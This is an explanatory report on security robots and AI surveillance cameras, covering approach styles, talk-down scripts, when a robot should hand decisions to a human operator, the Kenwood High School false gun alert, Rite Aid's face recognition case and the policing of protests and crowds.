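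Researchers first studied how a human guard walks up to people. The guard moved at 1.3 metres per second to tell someone off and 1.1 for a friendly purpose, and took a short cut at the end of the path. When a robot copied the sterner approach, significantly more pedestrians who were using a phone while walking complied with its request than when it used the friendly one. Over ten metres, the faster speed would save less than a second and a half, so people may respond to very slight cues. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which a robot's "furious anger" reduced how often children obstructed it, while two milder kinds of anger did not.

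Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and that they liked a punishing robot less and felt less safe around it. This is another reason not to let the station robot issue fines.

Measuring compliance and acceptance separately removes part of the conflict. A brisk approach may persuade a pedestrian to put a phone away but leave them feeling bullied. The requests also differ in how hard they are to follow, since putting away a phone is easy but leaving a warm station at midnight may not be. Compliance is a poor measure of success in a station, because a forceful robot would be rated successful even if the man who obeyed it was ill and staggered into the street.

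The most encouraging trial involved easy requests. For *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (2024), Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues interviewed three professional guards and then built a robot in a guard's uniform. For ten days at a children's amusement event in Japan, it led people to the end of the queue, made announcements, answered questions and told people off for misbehaving. Visitors generally did as it asked, and they and the staff mostly liked it. The researchers also interviewed people the robot had told off, which they had failed to do in an earlier trial of a shop robot. But families in a queue follow the robot's directions to get in, while the man on the station floor gains nothing obvious by obeying.

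### Talk-down scripts

Verkada, a Californian security company with 34,000 customers, sells cameras that can detect a person loitering and speak to them through a loudspeaker. *Verkada AI speaks to potential intruders* (Rogerson, 2026) gives an example of how a customer might set up after-hours warnings. The first message reminds the person that the property is private and asks them to come back during business hours. If they stay, a second message begins "Hey you, with the red hoodie and backpack" and tells them to leave before the alarms go off. The third is a "final warning" before "immediate action". After that, the system can set off a siren or strobe light, put a live agent on the loudspeaker, alert security staff or send for the police.

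The first message follows the de-escalation procedure fairly well. It is polite and includes a reason and a time when the person may return. The later ones are much worse because none includes a question that would invite someone to say they are hurt, lost or waiting for a colleague. The tone hardens simply because the person is still there, so a deaf person would reach the final warning without having heard the reminder. An operator can improve the sequence by bringing in the live agent after the first unanswered message, when the agent can still find out what is wrong.

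A question also makes the machine's mistakes less harmful. Verkada's chief executive, Filip Kaliszan, said the company's AI sometimes confuses fighting with hugging (Dina, 2026, *Filip Kaliszan says Verkada’s AI yells at intruders before they break in*). If the machine mistakes a couple's goodbye hug for a fight, "Is everything all right?" would only puzzle them, while a final warning could frighten them.

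### Deception and empty threats

LVT openly advertises deception. The company says on its product page that people have become desensitised to recorded warnings because they think nobody is watching. It therefore offers a lifelike voice that describes a person's clothes to create a "powerful illusion of a live guard". Verkada's system can also change its voice from one incident to the next, which the company says makes it work better against repeat offenders.

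An owner could reply that people have long used dummy cameras and lights on timers to bluff burglars. If an imaginary guard stops a theft without anyone getting hurt, it is hard to feel sorry for the thief. Kaliszan told Dina that much crime is opportunistic and that many people move on after a warning.

But the camera deceives everyone it speaks to, including people who need help. A woman being followed across a car park may hear the voice, believe that a guard can see her, and call out to him instead of running or phoning the police, even though no guard is listening. In the European Union, the duty to disclose AI may also forbid the pretence.

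Empty threats also lose their effect. Suppose a camera warns 50 people a month that the police are coming, and the police come for five of them. Anyone who spends time nearby will soon learn that the warning is false nine times out of ten, and have little reason to believe it when it is true. Kaliszan described the last step in Verkada's sequence as a message that the police are on the way. The machine should play that message only when a dispatcher has confirmed that they are. It should never threaten "immediate action" if all it can do is play another recording.

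Honest warnings may deter fewer people, at least at first. An operator who worries about this could randomly assign each night an honest script or a lifelike one, with a real person listening every night, and compare how many people leave and how many ask for help.

### Describing people aloud

Mentioning a red hoodie tells the person wearing it that the message is for them, even in a group. LVT points out that its system does this without face recognition. But everyone else in earshot also learns who is under suspicion, and if that person has done nothing wrong, the announcement has humiliated them in public. The software may also get the colour wrong under orange street lights, or mention a headscarf or a dress in a way that sounds insulting.

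A warning can be upsetting even when it doesn't describe anyone in particular. Wagner (2024), in *Urban Surveillance Is More Menacing Than Ever*, recalls walking past a restaurant in Chicago when a cheerful voice from above announced that she was being recorded. She had done nothing wrong and had thought she was alone, but the voice made her feel like a suspect. The camera's motion sensor triggered the same message for everyone who walked by.

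A robot has less need to describe clothing because it can turn towards the person and stop in front of them. If several people are sitting together, a robot or a fixed camera can refer to a place, as in "the person beside the ticket machine". Neither should mention a person's body, apparent age, race, sex or religion, or what they appear to be carrying.

### Hearing and language

If 5% of the robot's 2,000 monthly encounters involve someone who cannot hear or understand it, that is 100 encounters a month. The robot should show every line as large text on a screen as it speaks, with a simple picture of a door and an arrow for the exit. Turning up the volume helps few of these people. It doesn't help those who speak another language, and it makes a calm sentence sound like a shout. A slow, steady light can get the attention of someone wearing headphones, but a strobe could alarm them or trigger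 a seizure.

A 30-word warning takes 12 seconds to say at about 150 words a minute. Saying it in three languages takes 36 seconds, and a listener who knows only one of them understands at most a third of what they hear. The robot should therefore say one short sentence in the local language and display it in the other languages, then continue in whichever language the person answers in or selects. It should not guess the person's language from their face or clothes.

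How well a robot hears people matters as much as how well it speaks to them. Speech recognition can fail because of a strong accent, slurred speech or an echo in the station hall. If the software can't reliably make out what somebody said, the robot should ask them once to repeat it and, if that fails, let an employee listen. It should not treat a garbled answer as a refusal, because that would punish the person for a speech recognition error.

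### What the station robot says

The script below is for the man on the floor just after closing time. The robot drives up slowly from the front, stops three metres away and leaves the route to the exit clear. The five lines total fewer than 80 words and take about half a minute to say.

| When | What the robot says | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | "Hello. This is the station robot. Are you all right?" | He learns that a machine is speaking, and the first question is about his health, not the rule. |
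| If he says he is well | "The station has closed, and staff need to lock the doors. Do you need to stay for any reason?" | He hears why it matters and can mention his friend or a delayed train. |
| If he gives no reason and is still there two minutes later | "Sam, who works here, will speak to you now through this speaker." | Only an employee may ask him to leave, and he should know when a human takes over. |
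| Three minutes after Sam's request | "The station is closed. The exit beside the ticket office is open. Would you like someone to help you get there?" | This is the one reminder that the rule allows, and it gives him an easy way to agree. |
| Once a guard has accepted the call | "A guard is coming to talk to you. The robot will move back now." | Both statements are true, and he will not mistake the movement for an attack. |

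After the last line, and once it has moved back, the robot says nothing more unless the man asks it a question or needs urgent help. Repeating the reminder would pressure him without telling him anything new, and he might be more willing to talk to the guard if the robot has not spent ten minutes repeating it.

The robot may have to stop sooner. If the man does not react to the first line, the text or the light, the robot skips the rest and alerts the control room, because he may be unconscious. If he gives a reason for staying, Sam decides whether he can wait and where. If he shouts at the robot or tells it to go away, it backs off and Sam takes over the conversation. The robot does not answer insults or ask him to calm down. If he gets up and heads for the exit, it says "Thank you. Good night."

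## Deciding when to hand over to a human

In the script, Sam takes over at a fixed point because only an employee may ask the man to leave. Most of the station robot's encounters have no such obvious point, so the robot has to choose which encounters a person should see, and Sam has to know how far to trust its choices.

### How many alerts are real

Most of the robot's weapon alerts would be false even if its detector never missed a weapon. Now take threats of every kind, including fights, and software that misses some of them. Suppose that 10 of the month's 2,000 encounters are real threats. The software catches 95% of them, but it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the harmless encounters. The control room then receives:

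- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts
- 1,990 × 0.05 = 99.5 false alerts

Only 9.5 of the 109 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

Reviewing so many false alerts can make people careless. After 20 alerts, there is about a one in six chance that Sam has not seen a real threat, and Sam may start only glancing at each picture. The software is much better at finding encounters that Sam can ignore. Among the 1,891 encounters without an alert, there is on average one real threat every two months.

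Human review can also leave many false alerts in place. If Sam confirms 90% of the true alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones, Sam will confirm between eight and nine real threats a month and about ten harmless encounters, so more than half of the confirmed alerts would still be false. This assumes that Sam's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If both tend to mistake dark objects in poor light for guns, Sam will catch fewer of the software's errors.

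### A rule for handing over

Whether the robot should ask Sam depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter. Let p be the probability that the robot's planned action is right, L the harm if it is wrong, and c the cost of a human review, including the delay. If the robot acts alone, its expected harm is (1 − p)L. If it asks a human who always gets the answer right, the only cost is c. The robot should therefore hand over when

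(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

The units are arbitrary, so let 1 be the harm of a needless greeting, and suppose that a review costs 2.

| Planned action | Harm if wrong (L) | The robot should hand over when |
|---|---|---|
| Greet someone | 1 | Never |
| Order someone to leave | 20 | It is less than 90% sure |
| Call the police | 100 | It is less than 98% sure |

Even a greeting that was certain to be wrong would do less harm than asking Sam to review it. A police call based on a threat alert alone has a 91% chance of being wrong, so its expected harm is about 91, compared with 2 for asking Sam. To be 98% sure that the threat was real, the robot would need further evidence that was about 500 times as likely in a real threat as in a harmless encounter, and it will rarely have such evidence.

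By this formula, a robot that was 95% sure could order someone out by itself. The station robot has stricter limits and needs approval for every such order, which also protects people when its estimate of p is wrong. The formula is more useful for actions the robot may take alone. If a mistaken warning does 5 units of harm, the robot should ask Sam whenever it is less than 60% sure that the warning is right.

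The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basis of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and developed it further in 1970. A machine that could not identify a character could leave it for a person to read, which engineers call the "reject option". Chow showed that the best policy is to reject a character when the probability of the most likely reading falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Raising the threshold reduces errors but makes the machine reject more characters.

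Under Chow's rule, the loss from asking a human is fixed. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which the software also learns when the human is likely to be wrong. If e is the human's chance of error, the expected loss from asking is c + eL, so the robot should hand over when (1 − p − e)L > c. If Sam gets 5% of police decisions wrong, the threshold for a police call falls from 98% to 93%. Sam's error rate will vary, and may be much higher for a blurred picture at the end of a night shift.

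All these versions fail if p is badly calibrated. A system is well calibrated if the things it reports as 90% likely are true 90% of the time. If the robot puts the probability that calling the police is right at 99%, the rule gives an expected harm of 1, so the robot need not ask. But if such calls are right only 80% of the time, the expected harm is 20, ten times the burden of asking, and nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake.

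Differences in base rates are a common cause of bad calibration. If a vendor tests the robot's threat detector on videos of which half show a threat, 95% of its alerts will be right, but at the station, where threats are much rarer, only 9% will be. An operator therefore has to compare the software's stated probabilities with what happened at its own site. The robot would have to propose about 150 police calls without a mistake before the operator could be reasonably confident that its error rate was below 2%, which would take five months at 30 proposals a month.

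### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

A system can hand over promptly to a human who makes the right decision and still cause harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, eating crisps and waiting for a ride home. Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert, scanned the school's camera footage for objects resembling firearms. Omnilert's staff review the more likely detections before passing them to the school district (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district's safety staff either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it.

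Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 19:04, and by 19:06 the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official who works on school safety had reviewed and cancelled it.

At 19:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer based at the school. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 19:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen says in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him.

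Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and the Baltimore news outlet The Banner reported its findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal had also tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

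The inspector general attributed the software's gun alert to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, rather than to the crisp packet alone. Matthews adds that the packet's reflective surface contributed.

Three sets of people checked the alert before any police car set off. Omnilert's staff passed it on, the district's reviewers and the police official cancelled it, and the principal reported it to the school's police officer. The people responsible for the decision got it right within two minutes, but this did not protect the boys because somebody else could still act on the original alert.

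Fifteen people had received that alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district says that staff other than its reviewers get alerts only "for awareness purposes", but anyone who sees a picture of a possible gun on their phone can still raise the alarm. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and raising the alarm, about 14% of cancelled alerts would still lead to an alarm.

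Sending alerts to more people can help, since a reviewer may wrongly dismiss a real gun and a principal who knows the building may notice the mistake. But extra recipients make no difference if the system misses the gun and sends no alert. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, which killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, has sued Omnilert, alleging that it failed to detect the handgun before the first shots. When an alert is sent, a principal who doubts its cancellation should be able to challenge it by calling the person who cancelled it, and that person must answer.

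Going through the principal would also have been a poor response to a real gunman. The police arrived 19 minutes after the alert. If the reviewers had validated the alert at 19:06, the police would have arrived at 19:12, assuming they needed the same six minutes.

### What the filtering figures mean

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At these rates, out of 10,000 initial flags, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

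The students' lawyers treat the second figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. But someone deciding whether to call armed officers needs to know how often they are needed after an alert. Before anyone in the district had reviewed an alert, the chance was less than 1 in 100, and it was lower still once reviewers had cancelled the alert.

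According to the students' lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. Even if that was accurate, it would not have justified skipping human review. Using the figures for the station robot, a 10% chance of a mistaken police call has an expected harm of 10, five times the figure for asking a human. The score was probably also much too high. If nine out of ten alerts with that score involved a real gun, the district would have needed the police far more often, unless such scores were rare.

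The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software, which analyses objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. Software that does not use race as an input can still make more errors with some groups than with others. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts that the principal would have called the authorities if the boys had been white. Examining the software's design cannot settle this, because a person made that decision.

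### The lawsuit

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education and several school and police officials. Their lawyers allege in *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) that officers with guns drawn ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They also allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. The students accuse the police of unlawful stops and searches, school officials of failing to set up adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

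*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This goes further than the inspector general, who found that the district had procedures, but that weaknesses in them let a cancelled alert reach the police as if it were active. The district's reviewers had followed its procedure for cancelling alerts.

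Omnilert has said its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. The district and the police have defended the initial review but acknowledged problems with how the cancellation was handled. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

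The district retrained all its administrators in November 2025 and promised to adopt the inspector general's recommendations. These include reviewing how many people get alerts, training staff twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Training was a weakness, since investigators found no attendance logs for the original sessions. But even a trained principal may miss a line of text while enlarging a frightening picture, so it would be safer for the cancellation notice to cover the picture.

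### Rite Aid and the obedient employee

In December 2023 the FTC, the federal agency that enforces consumer protection law, accused the American drugstore chain Rite Aid of using face recognition recklessly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid had built a database with images of tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When a camera matched a customer to one of them, employees received an alert on their phones, which they had instructions to act on.

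Most entries in the database carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which the FTC says meant that employees should approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. According to the complaint, staff who acted on false matches followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* describes two of the cases. In one, an employee searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In the other, the system matched a Black woman to an image that employees had described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair", and staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

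An employee who compared that woman with the description would have seen the error at once. But the alert included an instruction, which was easy to follow without checking the match. Formally involving a human achieved little, because Rite Aid had already made the decision when it chose the instruction.

Some errors were obvious from the number of alerts. In one five-day period, the system generated over 900 alerts for a single image, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Even if the person in the image had visited five stores every day, only 25 of the 900 alerts, or less than 3%, would have been correct. The company could have seen this pattern even though an employee in one store could not, but the FTC says it did not track false matches. The company later required employees to report bad matches but did not make sure they did.

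Rite Aid settled the case by accepting a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. The settlement also requires the company to shut down any later biometric system if it has reason to believe the system's errors are putting customers at risk of harm.

The operator of a guard robot can reduce this danger by changing the order in which staff see things. Sam should first watch the video and say what is happening, and only then see what the robot proposes to do. Having to choose between "object in hand, not identifiable", "gun visible" and "no object" makes it harder for Sam to approve a police call by habit. The operator can also add old cases with known answers to the queue, without marking them, to check whether Sam is still paying attention.

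### The button in Huntington Park

A member of the public can also start a handover by asking for help. In 2019 a fight broke out in a park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, where the police had a Knightscope K5 robot with the word "POLICE" on its body. Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button several times. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, pausing now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that Guebara's companion called 911 instead, and that paramedics took away a woman with a bleeding head about 15 minutes later.

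The police chief, Cosme Lozano, said the button was not yet connected to his department. Its calls went to Knightscope, and only Knightscope could watch the robot's live video. The park had no signs explaining this, because the police did not want to advertise features that did not work yet. But people would expect a button on a machine marked "POLICE" to call the police. Guebara lost time pressing it and crouched in front of the camera in case the robot needed to see her face.

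A Knightscope executive told NBC News that the public's uncertainty about what the robots can do is integral to deterring crime. That uncertainty can also mislead people who need help, as can a camera that imitates a live guard. The operator can keep some of the deterrent by staying vague about where the cameras point, while telling people exactly how to get help.

The Huntington Park police later published encouraging figures. According to the trade magazine Government Fleet, crime reports in the robot's patrol area fell from 48 between June and December 2018 to 26 in the same months of 2019, while arrests rose from 11 to 14. The police described the robot as "fully operational" in the second period, although its emergency button was not connected to them for at least part of that time. The figures include no comparison with a similar area without a robot, and they would not include a call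 for help that went only to the manufacturer.

Pressing the station robot's button should always open a line to a person. The robot does not need to estimate p, because whoever pressed the button has asked for a human. Staff should press the button themselves at the start of every shift and time how long it takes someone to answer. If the line is not working, they should cover the button and display the emergency number.

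### Requirements for the control room

Each alert needs one named person to decide what happens, with a named deputy for breaks and illness. At the station, this is Sam during Sam's shift. Other employees may phone Sam to disagree, but they may not forward the robot's alert to the police. This restriction covers only the alert. A cleaner who sees a man with a knife should call the police immediately, because a human witness's account is far better evidence than the software's alert.

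Sam also needs options between cancelling an alert and calling armed officers, such as sending a guard to look from a distance, closing an entrance or moving people away. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) reports that when an AI system flagged a possible gun at the school, also in Baltimore County, the school relocated students and police found no threat. Moving students is disruptive but much less dangerous than pointing guns at them.

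A cancellation must reach everyone who received the alert, through the same channel, and replace the original picture. This is harder once the alert goes outside the school, and the inspector general warned that the Baltimore County school district loses control of an alert when the police become involved. The students' lawyers recommend logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. The lawyers represent one side in the lawsuit, but both proposals are sensible whoever wins, and the second requires only a phone call.

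The lawyers also want dispatchers to tell officers when a report began with an AI alert. The officers at Kenwood were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", which suggests that somebody had seen a weapon. Sam's message to the police should separate what a person has seen from what the software detected, for example: "The robot's camera has flagged a possible knife. An operator has watched the video and cannot tell what the object is."

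Response times should depend on the kind of request. Sam might have to answer the emergency button and threat alerts within 30 seconds, and requests to order someone out within three minutes. The operator should count how often Sam misses these targets instead of reporting an average, because nine answers that take ten seconds each and one that takes ten minutes average just over a minute.

It is easy to underestimate the number of staff needed by looking only at the average workload. Suppose each robot sends the control room about 200 cases a month, made up of 109 threat alerts and 90 requests for approval. At three minutes per case, each robot produces 20 minutes of work a day, so one operator handling ten robots would have three hours and 20 minutes of work. But if half of the cases arrive during the two busiest hours, the operator would have 50 minutes of work in each of those hours.

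Cases that arrive at random pile up when an operator is that busy. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a review, where u is the share of time the operator is busy. If u is five-sixths and reviews average three minutes, the average wait is 15 minutes. If Sam looks after only five robots, the wait falls to about two minutes. If Sam and a colleague share all ten, it falls to less than 40 seconds, because whoever is free can take the next case. A shared queue with clear ownership of each case is therefore better than giving each operator separate robots.

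A long queue also distorts the handover rule, because c includes the wait. If slow reviews raise c from 2 to 10, the rule would let a robot order someone out when it is only 50% sure, rather than 90%. A company could then expand its robots' powers just by cutting staff. To prevent this, the operator should calculate c from the response time it has promised and keep the limits on the robot's authority fixed regardless of the queue.

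### When nobody answers

Sam may be dealing with another emergency, or the connection may fail, so the robot must never treat silence from the control room as approval. The table gives a possible sequence for an ordinary request, such as permission to have someone leave. It does not apply to a suspected medical emergency, where the robot may call an ambulance at once.

| Time without an answer | What the robot does |
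|---|---|
| At first | Keeps its distance, leaves the exit clear and tells the person that it is contacting staff |
| After 1 minute | Alerts Sam's deputy |
| After 3 minutes | Calls a station guard, moves back and asks nothing more of the person |
| If it cannot reach anyone | Stops patrolling, parks away from the exits and displays the emergency number |

A threat alert that nobody answers is the hardest case. Suppose that failing to call the police during a real attack would do 1,000 units of harm, ten times as much as a mistaken call. If 8.7% of alerts are real, the expected harm is 87 from doing nothing and about 91 from calling the police. Doing nothing is slightly better, but a small change in the estimate of either harm would reverse that.

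The station robot can avoid this choice because it is allowed to call station guards without approval. It should alert Sam, Sam's deputy and the guards at the same time, and a guard who sees a weapon can call the police. The operator of a site with no guards at night has to decide in advance which mistake to risk. If the operator lets the machine call the police, the machine must tell them that no human has checked the alert.

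## Protests and crowds

Under the handover rule, the robot should ask a human before ordering one person out unless it is at least 90% sure. If it orders out 60 people who are sitting on the floor together, a mistake does at least 60 times as much harm, so by the same formula it would have to be more than 99.8% sure. Even that figure is too low, because it is calculated as if the 60 people were strangers who react separately, while each person in a crowd also sees how the robot treats everyone else.

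A protest also changes what counts as a mistake. People who sit down in a station to protest a fare rise may be breaking a station rule, but they may also be exercising a right that limits how anyone can respond.

### When the law protects people who break a rule

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, protects peaceful assembly. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and American courts do not apply it directly, though the US Constitution also protects assembly. The fullest interpretation of Article 21 is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37* (2020). The committee's independent experts monitor the treaty, and their comments guide courts and governments but do not bind them.

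The committee counts sit-ins and flash mobs as assemblies, and its interpretation can also cover non-violent civil disobedience. Protesters lose protection if they use violence, which typically means physical force likely to injure or kill somebody or seriously damage property. Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic do not count as violence. Protesters also keep their protection if they merely broke a domestic rule or failed to notify the authorities. One person's violence is not attributed to the others, and the assembly as a whole stops being peaceful only when serious violence is widespread.

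Authorities may restrict a peaceful protest, but they have to show that the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as public safety or the rights of other people. They may disperse a protest only in exceptional cases. If the protest is peaceful, the disruption it causes normally has to be serious and sustained to justify dispersal, and only an official with legal authority may give the order.

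The committee absolutely bans weapons that can kill people at an assembly without meaningful human control. The ban does not cover weapons that a person controls remotely, though the committee warns that these can escalate tensions. It also covers only lethal force, so a drone that released tear gas on its own would fall outside it, although the committee's general limits on force would still apply. Saudi Gazette (2020) reported that the office of Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, was already worried about "autonomous systems" that release tear gas.

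The committee holds that people in a public crowd keep their right to privacy, and that face recognition can violate it. A mask is not in itself a sign of violent intent. Clément Voule, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, gives police stricter advice in *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials to Promote and Protect Human Rights* (2024). He wrote that they should not use digital technology to categorise, profile or remotely identify protesters. By default, they should not keep the data they collect, except material about the use of force or human rights violations. According to Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*, the toolkit that accompanies the protocol also covers emotion recognition, fixed cameras and drones, and advises against any blanket authorisation.

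Voule recommends that police not deploy unproven technology at protests until it has passed technical testing and an independent human rights review. This would keep most guard robots away from protests. Hangzhou's traffic robots, whose accuracy figures come only from their manufacturer, would not qualify.

### Streets, malls and stations

A private robot's owner has no authority over a public street, so a protest there is a matter for the police. On private land, the committee gives weight to the owner's interests but does not treat them as decisive. It also asks whether the public routinely uses the space, how much the gathering interferes with the property, and whether the protesters have another reasonable way to reach their audience. It expects businesses to respect the right of assembly and to tolerate some disruption.

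Courts have often sided with owners. In *Appleby v United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre in north-east England had refused to let campaigners collect signatures there against a plan to build on a playing field. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation because the campaigners could still campaign elsewhere, but it left open a different result where a ban made protest practically impossible. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts governments, not mall owners, but states can give speech more protection. The Supreme Court held in *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980) that California could require a shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures.

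A station is harder to classify, because a public body may own it and still need to keep passengers moving. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that the authority that runs New York's airports could ban asking for money in the terminals but not handing out leaflets. The station's lawyer should find out in advance whether people may protest in the concourse and which employees may ask them to leave, because the robot cannot work this out from a rule about sitting on the floor.

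An owner should also be wary of using its own guards to police a protest. The committee says states may delegate law enforcement at an assembly to private security only in exceptional circumstances. Guards can still look after passengers and the building.

### How a crowd turns against the police

According to the elaborated social identity model, developed by the psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury, people in a crowd act on a shared sense of who "we" are and how people like us behave. That sense can change within minutes, depending on how the police treat them. The model differs from an old theory that people in crowds lose their reason, which would make any large gathering dangerous and early force prudent.

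In *Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004*, Stott, Adang and colleagues (2007) illustrate the model with the 1990 poll tax riot in London. Most demonstrators began the day seeing themselves as peaceful and different from the few who wanted a fight. Some sat down on the route of the march. The police then saw the whole crowd as a threat and used force fairly indiscriminately, which gave the peaceful majority something in common with the few. The majority came to see resistance as legitimate and the people who had wanted a fight as typical members of the group. The fighting that followed confirmed the police's belief that the whole crowd was hostile, so they used more force.

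At Euro 2004, a football tournament in Portugal, two police forces dealt with England fans in different ways. The force that policed the cities drew on the model. It put small numbers of officers in ordinary uniform among the fans and kept riot squads nearby but out of sight. The force that policed the resort of Albufeira relied more on visible riot squads.

On 12 June, 400 to 500 fans gathered in a Lisbon square, where about 15 uniformed officers were visible. The fans spilled onto the road, and the police pushed them back without violence. When officers detained two to four people, others threw things, and a squad in protective gear arrived. A group of 15 to 30 fans then advanced on the police line. Another fan ran in front of them and shouted, "We're English, where's your pride?" The group stopped, and the police reduced their numbers.

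Three nights later in Albufeira, about 20 people in a crowd of 400 attacked a bar. The police charged the attackers first, but then began hitting other fans, including one who had just cursed the attackers for starting trouble. After somebody threw a plastic chair, the police charged the entire crowd with batons. Some of the fans who scattered then turned on the police. Many others still disapproved of the violence, but the researchers saw none of them try to stop it.

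The comparison is suggestive but weak. The fans were not the same people in both places, and a strip of bars at two in the morning may be more dangerous than a city square, whoever polices it. The researchers also had more material from Lisbon, and two of them had developed the advice that the city police followed. A companion paper, *Tackling football hooliganism* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2008), used structured observations and a survey, and attributed the lack of disorder in match cities largely to the policing style. It is not an independent replication, because it shares most of its authors with the first paper and covers the same tournament.

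A robot could set off a similar process without touching anyone. If one person throws an object and the robot responds by giving the whole crowd a final warning, it gives everyone else a reason to side with the thrower.

### Dialogue policing

Dialogue officers are police who talk to organisers before a protest, stay with the crowd during it and pass what they learn to commanders. Wisconsin Law Journal (2024) traces the idea to Sweden about 20 years earlier, and reports that Milwaukee borrowed a dialogue team from Columbus, Ohio, for the 2024 Republican convention. An officer who knows the organisers can find out that a march has stopped because somebody fainted, and tell the commander before riot police move in.

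*The Portland Framework* (Stott, Noble and colleagues, 2026) is guidance that American police officers and researchers wrote together. It distinguishes "deep dialogue", in which the same officers build relationships with protest groups over a long period, from "shallow dialogue", which is occasional communication during an event. It recommends that dialogue officers be present from the start instead of after trouble begins. Commanders can still use force. The guidance describes itself as developmental, not definitive.

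Columbus adopted the approach after the protests of 2020 and a federal court order restricting its officers' use of force. Stott, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *The Columbus Model*, studied the change across more than 60 events. They concluded that it helped to contain conflict and that crowds began to restrain their own members, but they also reported resistance from both police and protesters. Wisconsin Law Journal calls Stott the architect of the Columbus team, so here too a designer of the policy helped to evaluate it. In Spokane, Washington, which modelled its team on Columbus's, an organiser told The Spokesman-Review that the dialogue officers had been "wonderful to work with". Other groups refuse to talk to the police, and Voule says that officers should not keep contacting them or penalise them for refusing.

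A guard robot can manage only shallow dialogue. It can relay a question to staff, but it lacks the trust that an officer earns from an organiser over months, and it cannot make promises on the station's behalf. It can help most by providing a working button that connects protesters to an employee who can make those promises.

### Machines at recent protests

Most of the police machines at recent protests were in the air. In June 2025, US Customs and Border Protection confirmed that it was flying Predator drones over Los Angeles to support immigration officers during protests against immigration raids. Smaller drones are spreading quickly. Hundreds of local American police departments have received waivers to fly surveillance drones that navigate with AI, according to *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* (Ludwig, 2026). A waiver makes it easier for a department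 to fly one over a protest, but does not show that it has done so. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) argues that legislators have little time left to regulate armed drones.

Hungary provided the clearest case of face recognition aimed at an assembly. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not take action against the participants. Nobody can count how many others stayed at home because they might be identified.

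Reports of a guard robot on the ground at a protest are hard to find, so the best evidence on how crowds treat such machines comes from driverless taxis. On 8 June 2025, people at the Los Angeles protests set fire to cars owned by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles after 5 vehicles* (2025) describes the charred remains of five cars in one street. A Waymo representative told Fortune (2025) that at least six were damaged in the protests.

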